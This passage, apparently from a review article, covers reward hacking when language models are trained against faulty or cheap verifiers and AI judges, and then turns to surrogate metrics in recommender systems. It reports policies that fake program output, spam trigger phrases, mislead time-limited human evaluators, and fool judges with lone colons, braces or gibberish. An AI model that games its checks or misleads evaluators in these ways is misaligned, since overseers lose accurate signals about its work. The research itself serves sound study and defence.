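Both words guaranteed full reward, but only "python" came with a way of answering that undermined the arithmetic. With "Certainly", the policy began with the word and then worked through the sum, mostly correctly. With "python", it wrote a program and made up the output, because it could not run code. In one example, it gave −33.054 for a sum whose answer is 79.637.

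Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage. They calculate each answer's learning signal from the exact check and average it over the answers that contain the trigger, the feature that the faulty verifier rewards. Suppose a quarter of the answers to each problem are correct, so correct answers get a signal of +1.73 and wrong ones −0.58. If 40% of the answers containing the trigger are correct, the trigger's conditional advantage is 0.4 × 1.73 − 0.6 × 0.58, or about +0.35. If only 10% are correct, it is about −0.35.

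The other factor is how often the trigger appears before training. To study the two together, the researchers examined 10,240 answers from the untrained OLMo model and looked for three-token phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They then did about 60 training runs, each with a verifier that accepted any answer containing a particular phrase. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Rewarded phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final gold reward |
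|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct answers. The policy soon used them all the time, so every answer passed and learning plateaued. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage spread only if they were common enough at the start. "Reason step by" was common enough, and the policy came to repeat the instruction containing it instead of answering the question. "Let me verify" was rarer, so rewards for correct answers reduced its use before it could spread, and accuracy finished close to the clean result.

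The outcome also depends on how reliably the trigger works. A trigger that always works earns the same reward as a correct answer and may be easier to produce. When "python" worked only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not end in total collapse. At 50%, a correct answer earned twice as much reward on average as the trigger, and the policy no longer exploited the word.

Conditional advantage and initial frequency can be calculated before training and distinguish plateaus from collapses much better than an error rate does. But calculating them requires exact verdicts and a known trigger, and they are properties of a particular verifier and policy rather than of the task. Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with an instruction-tuned Qwen model that never wrote "python", and the faulty verifier did not harm this model. However, accepting approximate answers made it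 collapse at most of the tolerances, where the untuned models had only plateaued.

### A lower error rate with a worse result

Egashira and colleagues found that accepting approximate answers on only one side of the correct value was less safe than accepting them on both sides, especially for OLMo, even though the one-sided verifier accepts fewer wrong answers. They suggest that a one-sided tolerance pushes the policy to systematically overestimate or underestimate.

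Suppose, for example, that the correct answer is 100 and the policy's answers vary around a mean that training can shift, with a standard deviation of 5. If the verifier accepts anything from 90 to 110, the pass rate is highest, at about 95%, when the mean is 100. If the verifier accepts only answers from 100 to 110, 48% pass when the mean is 100 and 68% pass when it is 105. The second verifier makes fewer errors, but it rewards the policy for moving its mean away from the correct answer.

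Occasional exact checks helped with plateaus more than with collapse. When the researchers replaced the faulty verifier with the exact one on every tenth step, the policies that would have reached a plateau came close to the usual final quality, but later. The policies that would have collapsed needed the exact check on every second step. The policies usually kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct work. A high cost ratio therefore matters less if the exact check is needed on only a tenth of the steps. But how often it is needed depends on the faulty verifier's errors, which the cost ratio doesn't measure.

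### Biases that take different times to exploit

Many tasks lack the exact answers of arithmetic and rely on an AI judge that scores responses against a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHERRL, an environment that plants known biases in such a judge. One judge scores the response normally, and another adds a bonus of 0.5 if the response has a chosen feature. The researchers treat the score without the bonus as the gold reward, although it comes from a language model and may itself be biased.

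They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction following and on health questions, with four biases for each: particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a particular format. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. The researchers counted hacking as starting at the step where the two rewards had clearly separated and the feature had become common in high-scoring responses.

They also measured how strongly each feature was associated with good responses during the first 60 steps, using an odds ratio. This is the odds that a good response has the feature, divided by the odds that a poor one has it. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good responses.

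| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Hacking begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Instruction following | Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Instruction following | Particular format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |

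Features that accompanied good responses tended to spread sooner, as phrases with a positive conditional advantage did in the arithmetic task. The rank correlation between odds ratio and the step at which hacking began is −0.83, but it is based on only six runs and excludes the two without hacking. In those two, the bonus went to blessing phrases in instruction following and to the particular format in health answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare for the policy to discover in the time available. Each bias did lead to hacking on the other task.

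The biases that took longest to exploit harmed the model's performance most. On a health benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. It scored 43.2 after training with a bonus for blessing phrases and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise. The self-praise bonus also led to the lowest score on an instruction-following benchmark. A short trial run could therefore have missed the most harmful of the four biases.

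### The wider evidence and its limits

Across 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi find a pattern like the one in the arithmetic experiments. Random errors mostly slow learning. False positives that the policy can learn to produce lead to plateaus or collapse. Systematic errors that the policy can't exploit reduce accuracy gradually or have limited effects. For example, leaky test suites raised the training reward without changing accuracy on new problems.

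This pattern explains results better than it predicts them. Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Unless someone already knows the trigger, the only way to find out whether a false positive is exploitable is to train the policy.

The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Few policies had more than 32 billion parameters. None of the studies covered training on the long tasks that software agents perform, where verifiers must check many steps. Several central results come from one random seed or one pairing of policy and judge.

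Relying on Qwen models is a particular problem because one Qwen mathematics model gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from training on random rewards, compared with 29.1 points from correct rewards. Rad's model predicts no systematic improvement from random rewards, because their J is zero. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse when trained on random rewards. One explanation is that the Qwen model had seen the problems before. Given the first 60% of a problem's text, it could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Others attribute the gain to clipping or to the strength of the starting model. Until the cause is known, Qwen models' apparent tolerance of noise on older mathematics benchmarks is weak evidence about other models and tasks.

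### What a single rate can forecast

Agreement between raters can predict how much random errors will slow training when a rater like them serves as the verifier. Suppose two raters judge independently, and each accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If half of the answers are correct, the raters agree 70% of the time and Cohen's kappa is 0.375. The square root of kappa, 0.61, equals the relative strength of the learning signal calculated earlier for this verifier. This relationship holds generally when raters have the same error rates and err independently, and when groups are large enough for their average and spread to be reliable.

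But kappa can't show whether training would improve the policy or make it worse. If both raters instead accept 30% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones, they still agree 70% of the time, and kappa remains 0.375. J is now −0.6, so training would make the policy worse. To tell the two cases apart, we need some outputs whose correct verdicts are known.

Even when measured against correct verdicts, a verifier's accuracy can be a poor guide to its usefulness for training. If only 5% of a policy's answers are correct, a verifier that rejects every answer is 95% accurate, but its J is zero and the policy learns nothing from it. The verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones is only 71% accurate on the same answers, but training with it would improve the policy.

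When errors are systematic, J measured on the starting policy's outputs can rank verifiers in the wrong order. The verifier that rejected English began with a J near zero but did little lasting harm. A verifier with a very low initial false-positive rate, and therefore possibly a high J, can cause a complete collapse. Initial error rates stop applying during training because the policy changes how often each error occurs.

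An audit before training may not find the error that matters. If a trigger appears in one output in a thousand, a check of 300 outputs will miss it 74% of the time. Training with 256 outputs per step would produce it about once every four steps, or roughly 128 times in 500 steps, even if it never became more common. Whether it spreads depends on how its reward compares with that of a correct answer and on what else the policy does when producing it. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, and searching for outputs that fool the verifier.

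## Cheap checks in place of expensive ones

Researchers deliberately introduced most of the verifier errors described so far. Outside such experiments, an error can arise because a full check costs too much and the developer uses a partial one instead. A high cost ratio makes that choice tempting, but whether it leads to reward hacking depends on which partial check the developer picks.

### Two checks with the same cost

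Suppose a model writes reports that each contain 20 factual claims, and at first each claim has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. Checking all 20 is too expensive, so two developers each check only two claims per report and accept the report if both claims are right. One developer always checks the first two claims, and the other picks two at random. Each method costs a tenth as much as a full check. Each developer accepts 81% of the early reports, but would accept 12% with a full check.

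Now suppose the policy starts getting the first two claims right and inventing the other 18. The fixed check accepts every such report. The random check accepts about one in 190, because it passes a report only when it picks the two true claims. Under the random check, the policy can raise its reward only by getting more claims right. Both cases have the same cost ratio and the same error rate before training, so neither measure can predict which developer will have a problem.

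### People with three to ten minutes

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a substitute that takes less effort replaces careful human judgment. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models with 7 billion parameters on two tasks, then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training.

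In the question-answering task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators had the passage but only three minutes, and most people need about 15 minutes to read that much text. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests.

The training rewards came from reward models and tests, not directly from these evaluators. For question answering, one reward model was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' responses. For programming, the reward was for passing the two simplest of about 34 tests. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average.

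Correctness barely changed, but people approved of the outputs more often and made more mistakes when judging them:

| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| General preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

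In one case, evaluators' judgments were less accurate than chance. They spent slightly more time on the programs written after training (558 seconds, compared with 540), so they had not become careless. Those programs were harder to read and better at passing the evaluators' own tests. One of them passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

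These results are better evidence about the substitute check than about the cost ratio. In the programming task, a computer can run all 34 tests almost immediately, but the researchers withheld the full check to imitate human evaluators. People had no time limit when they judged the similar arguments, so haste cannot explain that reward model's flaws. Wen and colleagues also trained models with the correct verdicts as the reward, keeping the task and the time limit the same. Correctness then improved, and people's false-positive rate rose much less.

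### A failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain a significant part of these findings. They argue that the bugs made the training setup unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

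The model may not have seen the passages during training. The original description of the training data lists only the question and the answer options as inputs for question answering. A model that can't see the passage has little chance of working out the right answer, but it can still learn to argue well. Some of the published arguments do quote the passage, so the model may have seen part of it. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, mentions that an AI model found truncated inputs in the code, but the writer had not checked this finding.

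The effect sizes are therefore unreliable, and it is unclear whether the results of the other experiments would hold after similar corrections. The original study is best read as an early demonstration, in models that are small and old by current standards, of how a policy could exploit a partial check.

### A cheap judge and a costly one

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment that changed only the judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had a rubric of weighted criteria, and the reward was the weighted share that an AI judge considered met. The cheap judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the other, GPT-OSS-120B, was "substantially more expensive to run", though the researchers give no prices. A panel of three stronger models scored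 the same responses, but its scores were not used in training.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge marked as met but had marked as unmet 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel models reject. If the judge newly credits 100 equally weighted criteria and all three models reject the same 39, the rate is 39%.

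| Field and judge | Agreement with panel before training | Verdicts that wrongly gave credit | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, cheap | 82.9% | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine, costly | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, cheap | 75.8% | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science, costly | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The exploitation rate can be above zero even if the policy has learned no tricks, because a judge that makes random mistakes will sometimes credit a criterion that it rejected earlier. The rate can also rise because real improvement slows down. For example, if 39 new credits are wrong, the rate is 39% when another 61 are right, but 65% when only 21 are.

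Scores on HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with rubrics written by physicians, support the conclusion that the cheap judge did harm. With the cheap judge, the policy's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then slipped to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. The cheap judge's rewards kept rising throughout. With the costly judge, the score reached 31.9% and finished at 31.6%. The decline with the cheap judge is overoptimization, but a mild case, because the policy remained well above its starting level.

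For larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate in medicine also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. The two judges made similar kinds of mistakes, but the cheap one made about seven times as many. Both judges gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, implied a required statement without making it, or merely touched on the right topic.

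These results are tentative because each setting had only one training run and the panel may not be much better than the costly judge. On criteria that human experts had also judged, the costly judge matched the experts about as well as the individual panel models did. Some of the "exploitation" that remained under the costly judge could therefore be the panel's error.

The experiment shows that a better judge can reduce hacking on the same task, but a higher price doesn't reliably mean a better judge. GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller version of the expensive judge, agreed with the panel on about 90% of verdicts in both fields. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has more total parameters than GPT-OSS-20B, agreed on only 62–68%. A developer who tested several judges might have found a good one without paying for the most expensive.

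### When the rubric is incomplete

Even a judge that applies a rubric perfectly cannot penalize faults the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the policy trained with the costly medical judge to the original model. The three panel models rated the trained policy higher on 85.8% of prompts when they applied the rubric, but rated the original model higher on 78.4% of prompts when they judged quality without it.

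The trained policy's answers were more complete but otherwise worse. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. The average response grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. This fits the rubrics' emphasis, because 90.2% of their weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. The researchers did not test whether rebalancing the rubrics would prevent the decline, so they did not establish that the imbalance caused it.

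The judges' prompt may also have exaggerated the decline. For the comparison without rubrics, it included instructions to look closely for false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. On HealthBench questions, where the rubrics give more weight to avoiding faults, the trained policy lost only 0.24 points in overall quality.

A more expensive judge would not fix this kind of omission, but spending more on the rubric might. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which rubrics written without reference answers led to a HealthBench score of 32.0, compared with 35.9 for rubrics written with them. The cost ratio includes the cost of checking an output but not the cost of deciding what to check.

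### A more accurate verifier that training exploited

In mathematics, a verifier that needs more compute can be easier to exploit than one that needs less. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) compared hand-written rules with language models that check whether an answer matches the answer key. More than 99% of the answers the rules accepted were correct. But the rules recognized only 86% of correct answers on average, because they missed some equivalent forms, such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes".

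To recover these answers, the researchers had a small language model check everything the rules rejected. This raised the trained policy's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3% and added 25.7% to the training time. Fine-tuning the small model improved its precision and recall on a fixed set of answers, but about 450 steps into its training, the policy had learned to fool the model by answering with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish. The proxy reward rose sharply while the gold reward, based on GPT-4o's verdicts, fell steeply.

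Huang and colleagues also tested how often each verifier accepted answers of these kinds when they wrote the fake answers themselves:

| Second verifier | Precision | Recall | Accepts empty symbols | Accepts gibberish | Hacked in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.68 | 0.49 | 23.6% | 20.8% | No |
| Fine-tuned model, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.73 | 0.62 | 29.5% | 10.6% | Yes |
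| xVerify, 3 billion parameters | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.2% | 0.0% | No |

Precision and recall here cover only answers that the rules rejected, which are the hard cases. Accuracy did not predict which of the three verifiers would be hacked, since neither the least accurate nor the most accurate was. The attack tests did show that xVerify was safe, but not which of the other two would be hacked. The original model accepted gibberish twice as often as the fine-tuned one, yet the policy never exploited it. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find the original model's faults.

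xVerify gives its verdict directly, while the other two models write out their reasoning first. Huang and colleagues suggest that a response can steer this reasoning, for example by asserting that the answer is correct. Size mattered less than design. A version of xVerify with half a billion parameters accepted wrong answers in at most 0.4% of the main attack tests, while a Qwen mathematics model with 72 billion parameters accepted 37.8% of wrong answers that came with an explanation.

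Rules can have exploitable gaps too. Gupta and Joshi describe a configuration that accepts answers that are off by one when the correct answer is 10,000 or larger. The rules in Huang's experiments resisted hacking because of what they compared, not because of their low checking cost.

### Judges that accept empty answers

Larger judges have also accepted nearly empty responses like the opening brace. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave judges responses such as a lone colon or an opening phrase with no reasoning after it. GPT-4o accepted the colon in up to 35% of cases, depending on the dataset. Gupta and Joshi report that the average acceptance rate across ten such responses was 14.6% for GPT-4o, 66.8% for a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters and 80.6% for a Llama model with 70 billion.

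An ordinary accuracy test can miss this weakness, as it can any rare trigger, because honest attempts at a problem rarely consist of a colon. A policy can still find it during training. When Zhao and colleagues trained a policy against a vulnerable judge, about 94% of its outputs eventually consisted only of the phrase "Thought Process:". Nobody had planted the judge's weakness, but the effect resembled the collapse that Egashira and colleagues produced with the word "python".

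Whether the policy finds such a response can depend on chance. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Li, Wu and Liu in which five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty outputs that became fixed within about 170 steps. The runs differed only in their random seed, so measuring the task, or the judge before training, could at best have shown how likely a run was to collapse, not which runs would.

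Training judges on known tricks helps but may not cover new ones. Zhao and colleagues trained judges to reject truncated responses, and those judges then accepted almost no nearly empty answers, but they were not tested in reinforcement learning. Li's team used their hardened judges in reinforcement learning, and none of the eight collapses that had occurred across two datasets recurred. A new search still found short phrases that made those judges accept 9–31% of wrong answers.

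### How far accuracy predicts the direction of training

A judge's accuracy has some value as a forecast, since a very inaccurate judge is a bad sign. *VerifyBench* (Yan et al., 2025) tested judges that compare a response with a reference answer. According to Gupta and Joshi, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a policy perform worse than it did before training, while judges with an accuracy of 92% or more improved it.

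Those thresholds don't carry over to other settings. In Mahmoud and colleagues' science experiment, the cheap judge agreed with the panel on only 76% of verdicts, yet the panel's score for the policy rose from 0.30 to a peak of about 0.36 and stayed above its starting level. The thresholds measure accuracy against reference labels, whereas the 76% measures agreement with a panel on individual criteria. Extra accuracy may also add little when a verifier is already good. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify is far more accurate on fixed answers than a common rule-based checker but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

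### Using an expensive check sparingly

When a second check covers only some outputs, the choice of outputs determines which errors it can correct. Huang's combined verifier sends only rejected answers to the second model, so it can recover correct answers but cannot catch wrong ones that the rules accepted. It also gives every rejected answer another chance to pass, which is how the opening brace earned a reward. Checking a random sample of accepted answers would help catch the wrong answers that the rules let through.

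An expensive check can also show when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues ran their panel on 300 prompts every 25 steps. When they trained with the cheap medical judge, the panel's score peaked around step 250, but the judge's own score kept rising almost to the end of training and so gave no reason to stop.

They also found a cheaper signal that requires no outside judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled responses, and measured how much less likely the policy was to write those responses without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing the rubric. Within each run, the gap's size tracked the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and the stopping time it indicated was within 100 steps of the panel's peak. They used the gap only to monitor training. If it became part of the reward, the policy might learn to shrink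 it without writing better answers.

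## Delayed outcomes in recommender systems

When an outcome takes months to appear, a developer has to reward something that appears sooner. Developers of recommender systems, which choose videos, posts or songs for each user, faced this problem well before developers of language models did. Platforms want users to be satisfied and still using the service months later, but they rank items mostly by predicted clicks, viewing time, comments and other early signs of engagement.

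Platforms have tested these early measures more than anyone else because they run so many A/B tests, which randomly assign users to an old or a new version of a service. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, collected the experience of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year. A typical experiment lasts three days to three months, but the companies care about results over quarters or years. The standard problem is to use a week of clicks, likes and return visits to predict how a ranking change will affect the number of daily users in six months.

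Platforms use the early measures to rank items by predicted engagement and to choose which changes to launch after short experiments. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that launch experiments usually run for one or two weeks, and that teams then measure their progress over 6–12 months against a holdout group, which doesn't receive the new features. Choosing among a few candidate changes is weaker optimization than reinforcement learning, so results from A/B tests may understate the effect of stronger optimization on the same measures.

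### The surrogate index

An early outcome that stands in for a later one is a surrogate. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, proposed a way to combine several surrogates into one prediction. It uses two datasets. The first comes from an experiment and shows who received the treatment (the change under test) and what happened to the surrogates, but not the late outcome. The second is historical and contains the surrogates and the late outcome, but not the treatment. The method has three steps:

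1. Use the historical data to predict the late outcome Y from the surrogates S and people's earlier characteristics X. This prediction, E[Y | S, X], is the surrogate index.
2. Calculate the index for everyone in the experiment.
3. Compare the average index of people who received the treatment with that of people who did not.

Suppose a change adds 0.2 visits and 0.5 hours of viewing per user per week. In the historical data, each extra weekly visit is associated with 3 percentage points more retention after six months, and each extra hour with 1 point. The predicted effect on retention is 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.1 points.

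This prediction equals the true effect on average if three assumptions hold. First, the people who did and did not receive the treatment must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. Second, the relationship between surrogates and outcome must be the same in both datasets. The third assumption, surrogacy, is the hardest to defend. It requires that, among people with the same surrogates and earlier characteristics, the outcome is unrelated to whether they received the treatment. The treatment can therefore affect the outcome only through the surrogates, and no unmeasured factor may influence both the surrogates and the outcome.

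The final version of *The Surrogate Index* (2025) proves that these assumptions have no testable implications in the two datasets. A developer can detect a bad surrogate only by observing the late outcome in an experiment. In the paper's example, clicks on an online advertisement are a surrogate for purchases. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked were often interested in buying, so clicks predicted purchases. A clickbait advertisement gets clicks without creating interest, so predictions based on the old relationship are wrong. Adding time spent on the seller's website as a second surrogate would probably reduce the error.

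Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training program in California. Using outcomes from the first six quarters, they got estimates close to the program's effect on employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than if they had waited for the full nine years of data. A surrogate can therefore work well even when the delay is very long, although six quarters is much longer than most A/B tests. Sigerson and colleagues warn that the narrow confidence intervals don't include bias from a bad surrogate, so the index can give precise but wrong estimates.

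### A surrogate that predicts the wrong direction

A surrogate can correlate strongly with the outcome across users and still mislead about the effect of a change. Suppose half of a news site's users have little free time and half have a lot, and those with more time both click more and return more often. The site introduces clickbait headlines, which add four clicks a week for every user. The articles disappoint readers, and retention falls by three percentage points in both groups.

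| Users | Weekly clicks, before → after | Six-month retention, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Little free time | 10 → 14 | 50% → 47% |
| A lot of free time | 30 → 34 | 80% → 77% |
| All | 20 → 24 | 65% → 62% |

Before the change, users with 20 more clicks had retention 30 percentage points higher, or 1.5 points per click. An index based on clicks therefore predicts that four more clicks will raise retention from 65% to 71%, but retention falls to 62%. The correlation across users is just as strong after the change as before, so monitoring it would not reveal the problem.

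The index is wrong for two reasons. First, free time causes both clicks and retention, so clicks predict retention without affecting it. If that were the only problem, retention would stay at 65% and the index would merely be too optimistic. Second, retention falls because of disappointment, which does not act through clicks. Another surrogate that measures disappointment, such as how often readers leave an article within seconds, might have detected the fall.

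Statisticians call such a reversal the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that surrogacy can fail even when the treatment works entirely through the surrogate, if users differ in unmeasured ways. Suppose a treatment leads half of the users to click five more times a week, with no effect on their retention, and the other half to click one time fewer, which lowers their retention by two points. Average clicks rise by two, while average retention falls by one point.

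### Changes whose effects reversed

YouTube optimized its recommendations for clicks alone until 2012, when it added watch time to the target. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the company reported that clicks fell in the short term but retention rose in the long term. They give no effect sizes, and YouTube was describing its own success. Retention took just as long to observe after the switch as before it, so the improvement came from a better proxy, not a shorter delay.

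Sigerson and colleagues describe four other cases in which the early result pointed the wrong way:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking for a random group of users | Impressions up about 0.4% after one month | Lower overall activity after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in a holdout group after three months |
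| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |
| Bing deliberately made its search results worse | Users put more effort into refining their queries | Users came back less often |

All four changes affected the quality or relevance of what users received. Cunningham and colleagues report that many platforms find a negative correlation between their quality scores and predicted engagement, so an algorithm that ranks by engagement alone tends to select lower-quality items. The Bing case shows most clearly why an early measure can fail. Users entered more queries because they could not find what they were looking for, but the increase could be mistaken for enthusiasm.

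The experts named two other situations where reversals are more common. In some games, charging players aggressively raises revenue at first but loses money as players leave. In pricing experiments for travel, the time between booking and departure can bias the early result. In all of these situations, knowing how the change affects users would give a better warning of a reversal than knowing how long the outcome takes.

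### How often early results mislead

The experts agreed that such reversals are rare. Microsoft researchers reported that they could not find an experiment in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction.

The most detailed evidence comes from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined 1,098 test versions of its personalization algorithms. They used the first 14 days of an outcome to predict its average over 63 days, then compared the conclusions from the prediction with those from the full 63 days. The conclusions agreed about 95% of the time. Of the versions that Netflix would have launched based on the prediction, 79% also had a significant positive effect over 63 days. These launches would have included 65% of all the versions with a significant positive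 effect over 63 days and none with a significant negative effect.

The 95% agreement rate overstates how well the index predicts the 63-day results. About 79% of the 63-day results were not significant, so a rule that always reported "no significant effect" would have agreed 79% of the time. The 95% also doesn't quite fit the other published figures. About 86.5% of the index results were not significant, so the two sets of conclusions could have agreed at most 92.5% of the time. The 63-day average also includes the 14 days used to predict it, which guarantees some agreement. These results provide little evidence about outcomes that appear after a year.

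A company might accept an imperfect surrogate because it allows more experiments in the same time. Zhang's team calculated that a surrogate that finds 65% of the good changes requires about 53% more experiments to get the same total benefit. Shortening each experiment from two months to two weeks could allow up to four times as many. The calculation assumes that further experiments cost little and would be just as likely to succeed.

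Early results predict the direction of an effect more reliably than its size. At Pinterest, adding notification badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first, but the effect later shrank to 2.5%. On the streaming service Pandora, some effects of changing the amount of advertising were more than twice as large after a year as after two months. The experts estimated that on social media, a ranking change takes about a month to reach half of its long-term effect on daily use. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, it would reach about 15% of that size after one week and 28% after two. A change with a large, slow benefit could then look worse in a short test than one with a small, fast benefit, even though the test showed the right sign for both.

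Firms publish selectively, which makes it hard to estimate how often surrogates fail. Sigerson and colleagues think published work overstates reversals because they make interesting stories. But teams usually stop an experiment early if its effect is very good or very bad, so long experiments include few of the changes most likely to do serious harm. Companies also have a reason to publicize their successes, and some of the least flattering evidence, including the Facebook ranking experiment, comes from leaked documents. Some of these biases raise the apparent failure rate and others lower it, and nobody outside the companies can tell which effect is larger.

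### Learning surrogates from past experiments

A company with many completed experiments can look for early measures whose changes correlated with changes in the late outcome. This avoids relying on differences between users, such as free time, but the correlation can still be spurious. If a test group happens to include more enthusiastic users, both its early engagement and its retention will be higher. Chance differences like this make the estimated effects on the two measures correlate across experiments, even if none of the tested product changes had any effect.

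Correlated chance errors can make effects on an early and a late measure look related when they are not. Suppose the true effects are unrelated, and chance contributes as much variance to each estimate as the true effects do. If the chance errors have a correlation of 0.8, the estimated effects will have a correlation of 0.4. Running more experiments of the same size does not remove this bias. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) reports the bias in 96 comparisons at Netflix. The paper's correction estimates how much of the correlation comes from chance and subtracts it.

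Netflix used this method to build a new proxy metric from several early measures. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025) compared launch decisions based on the old and new metrics across 123 past experiments. The new metric did better, and Netflix adopted it and has since calculated it for 257 tests. The researchers chose past tests that resembled the future tests they wanted to inform, which is sensible but limits the result to that kind of change.

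Adopting a short-term metric as a target can change its relationship to the long-term outcome. Sigerson and colleagues give an example they call metric gaming. A team finds that engagement on day 7 predicted engagement on day 60 in past experiments, so it sends users a notification every seven days. Engagement on day 7 rises, but people who return because of a notification may be no more attached to the service than before. This is the causal form of Goodhart's law, and the past experiments could not have revealed it because none of them tried to raise day-7 engagement directly.

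### When the outcome is only missing

Some delays, such as those in Spotify's podcast recommendations, make a developer wait for data but don't make the proxy misleading. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) notes that most work on recommenders that respond to recent behavior still optimizes each recommendation without regard to its long-term effect. Spotify's researchers instead tried to optimize how much a user engages with a podcast in the 60 days after a recommendation. *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work showing that this can significantly improve the user experience.

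A new podcast has no 60-day results. An algorithm that waits for them will recommend the podcast for two months without feedback, and one that uses only first-day clicks may favor podcasts that people soon abandon. McDonald's team treats the unobserved part of the 60 days as missing data and estimates it from what listeners have done so far. Suppose that first-week listening has a correlation of 0.6 with 60-day listening. If both are normally distributed, knowing first-week listening removes 36% of the variance in 60-day listening. Each further week of data removes more, until the actual result is known on day 60.

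A 2025 successor to *Impatient Bandits* contrasts this approach with methods that treat early outcomes as perfect surrogates. If first-week listening is misleading for a particular podcast, a method that relies on it permanently will keep repeating the error. Still collecting the 60-day figure makes it possible to correct the error, so the delay slows learning but doesn't change what the system is optimizing.

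### Engagement against considered preferences

Waiting longer for an outcome does not help if that outcome is a poor measure of what people want. Retention is often the best outcome a platform can observe, and engagement ranking does increase use of the service. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which users given a mostly chronological feed spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months. But people can spend time on a service and later wish they had not.

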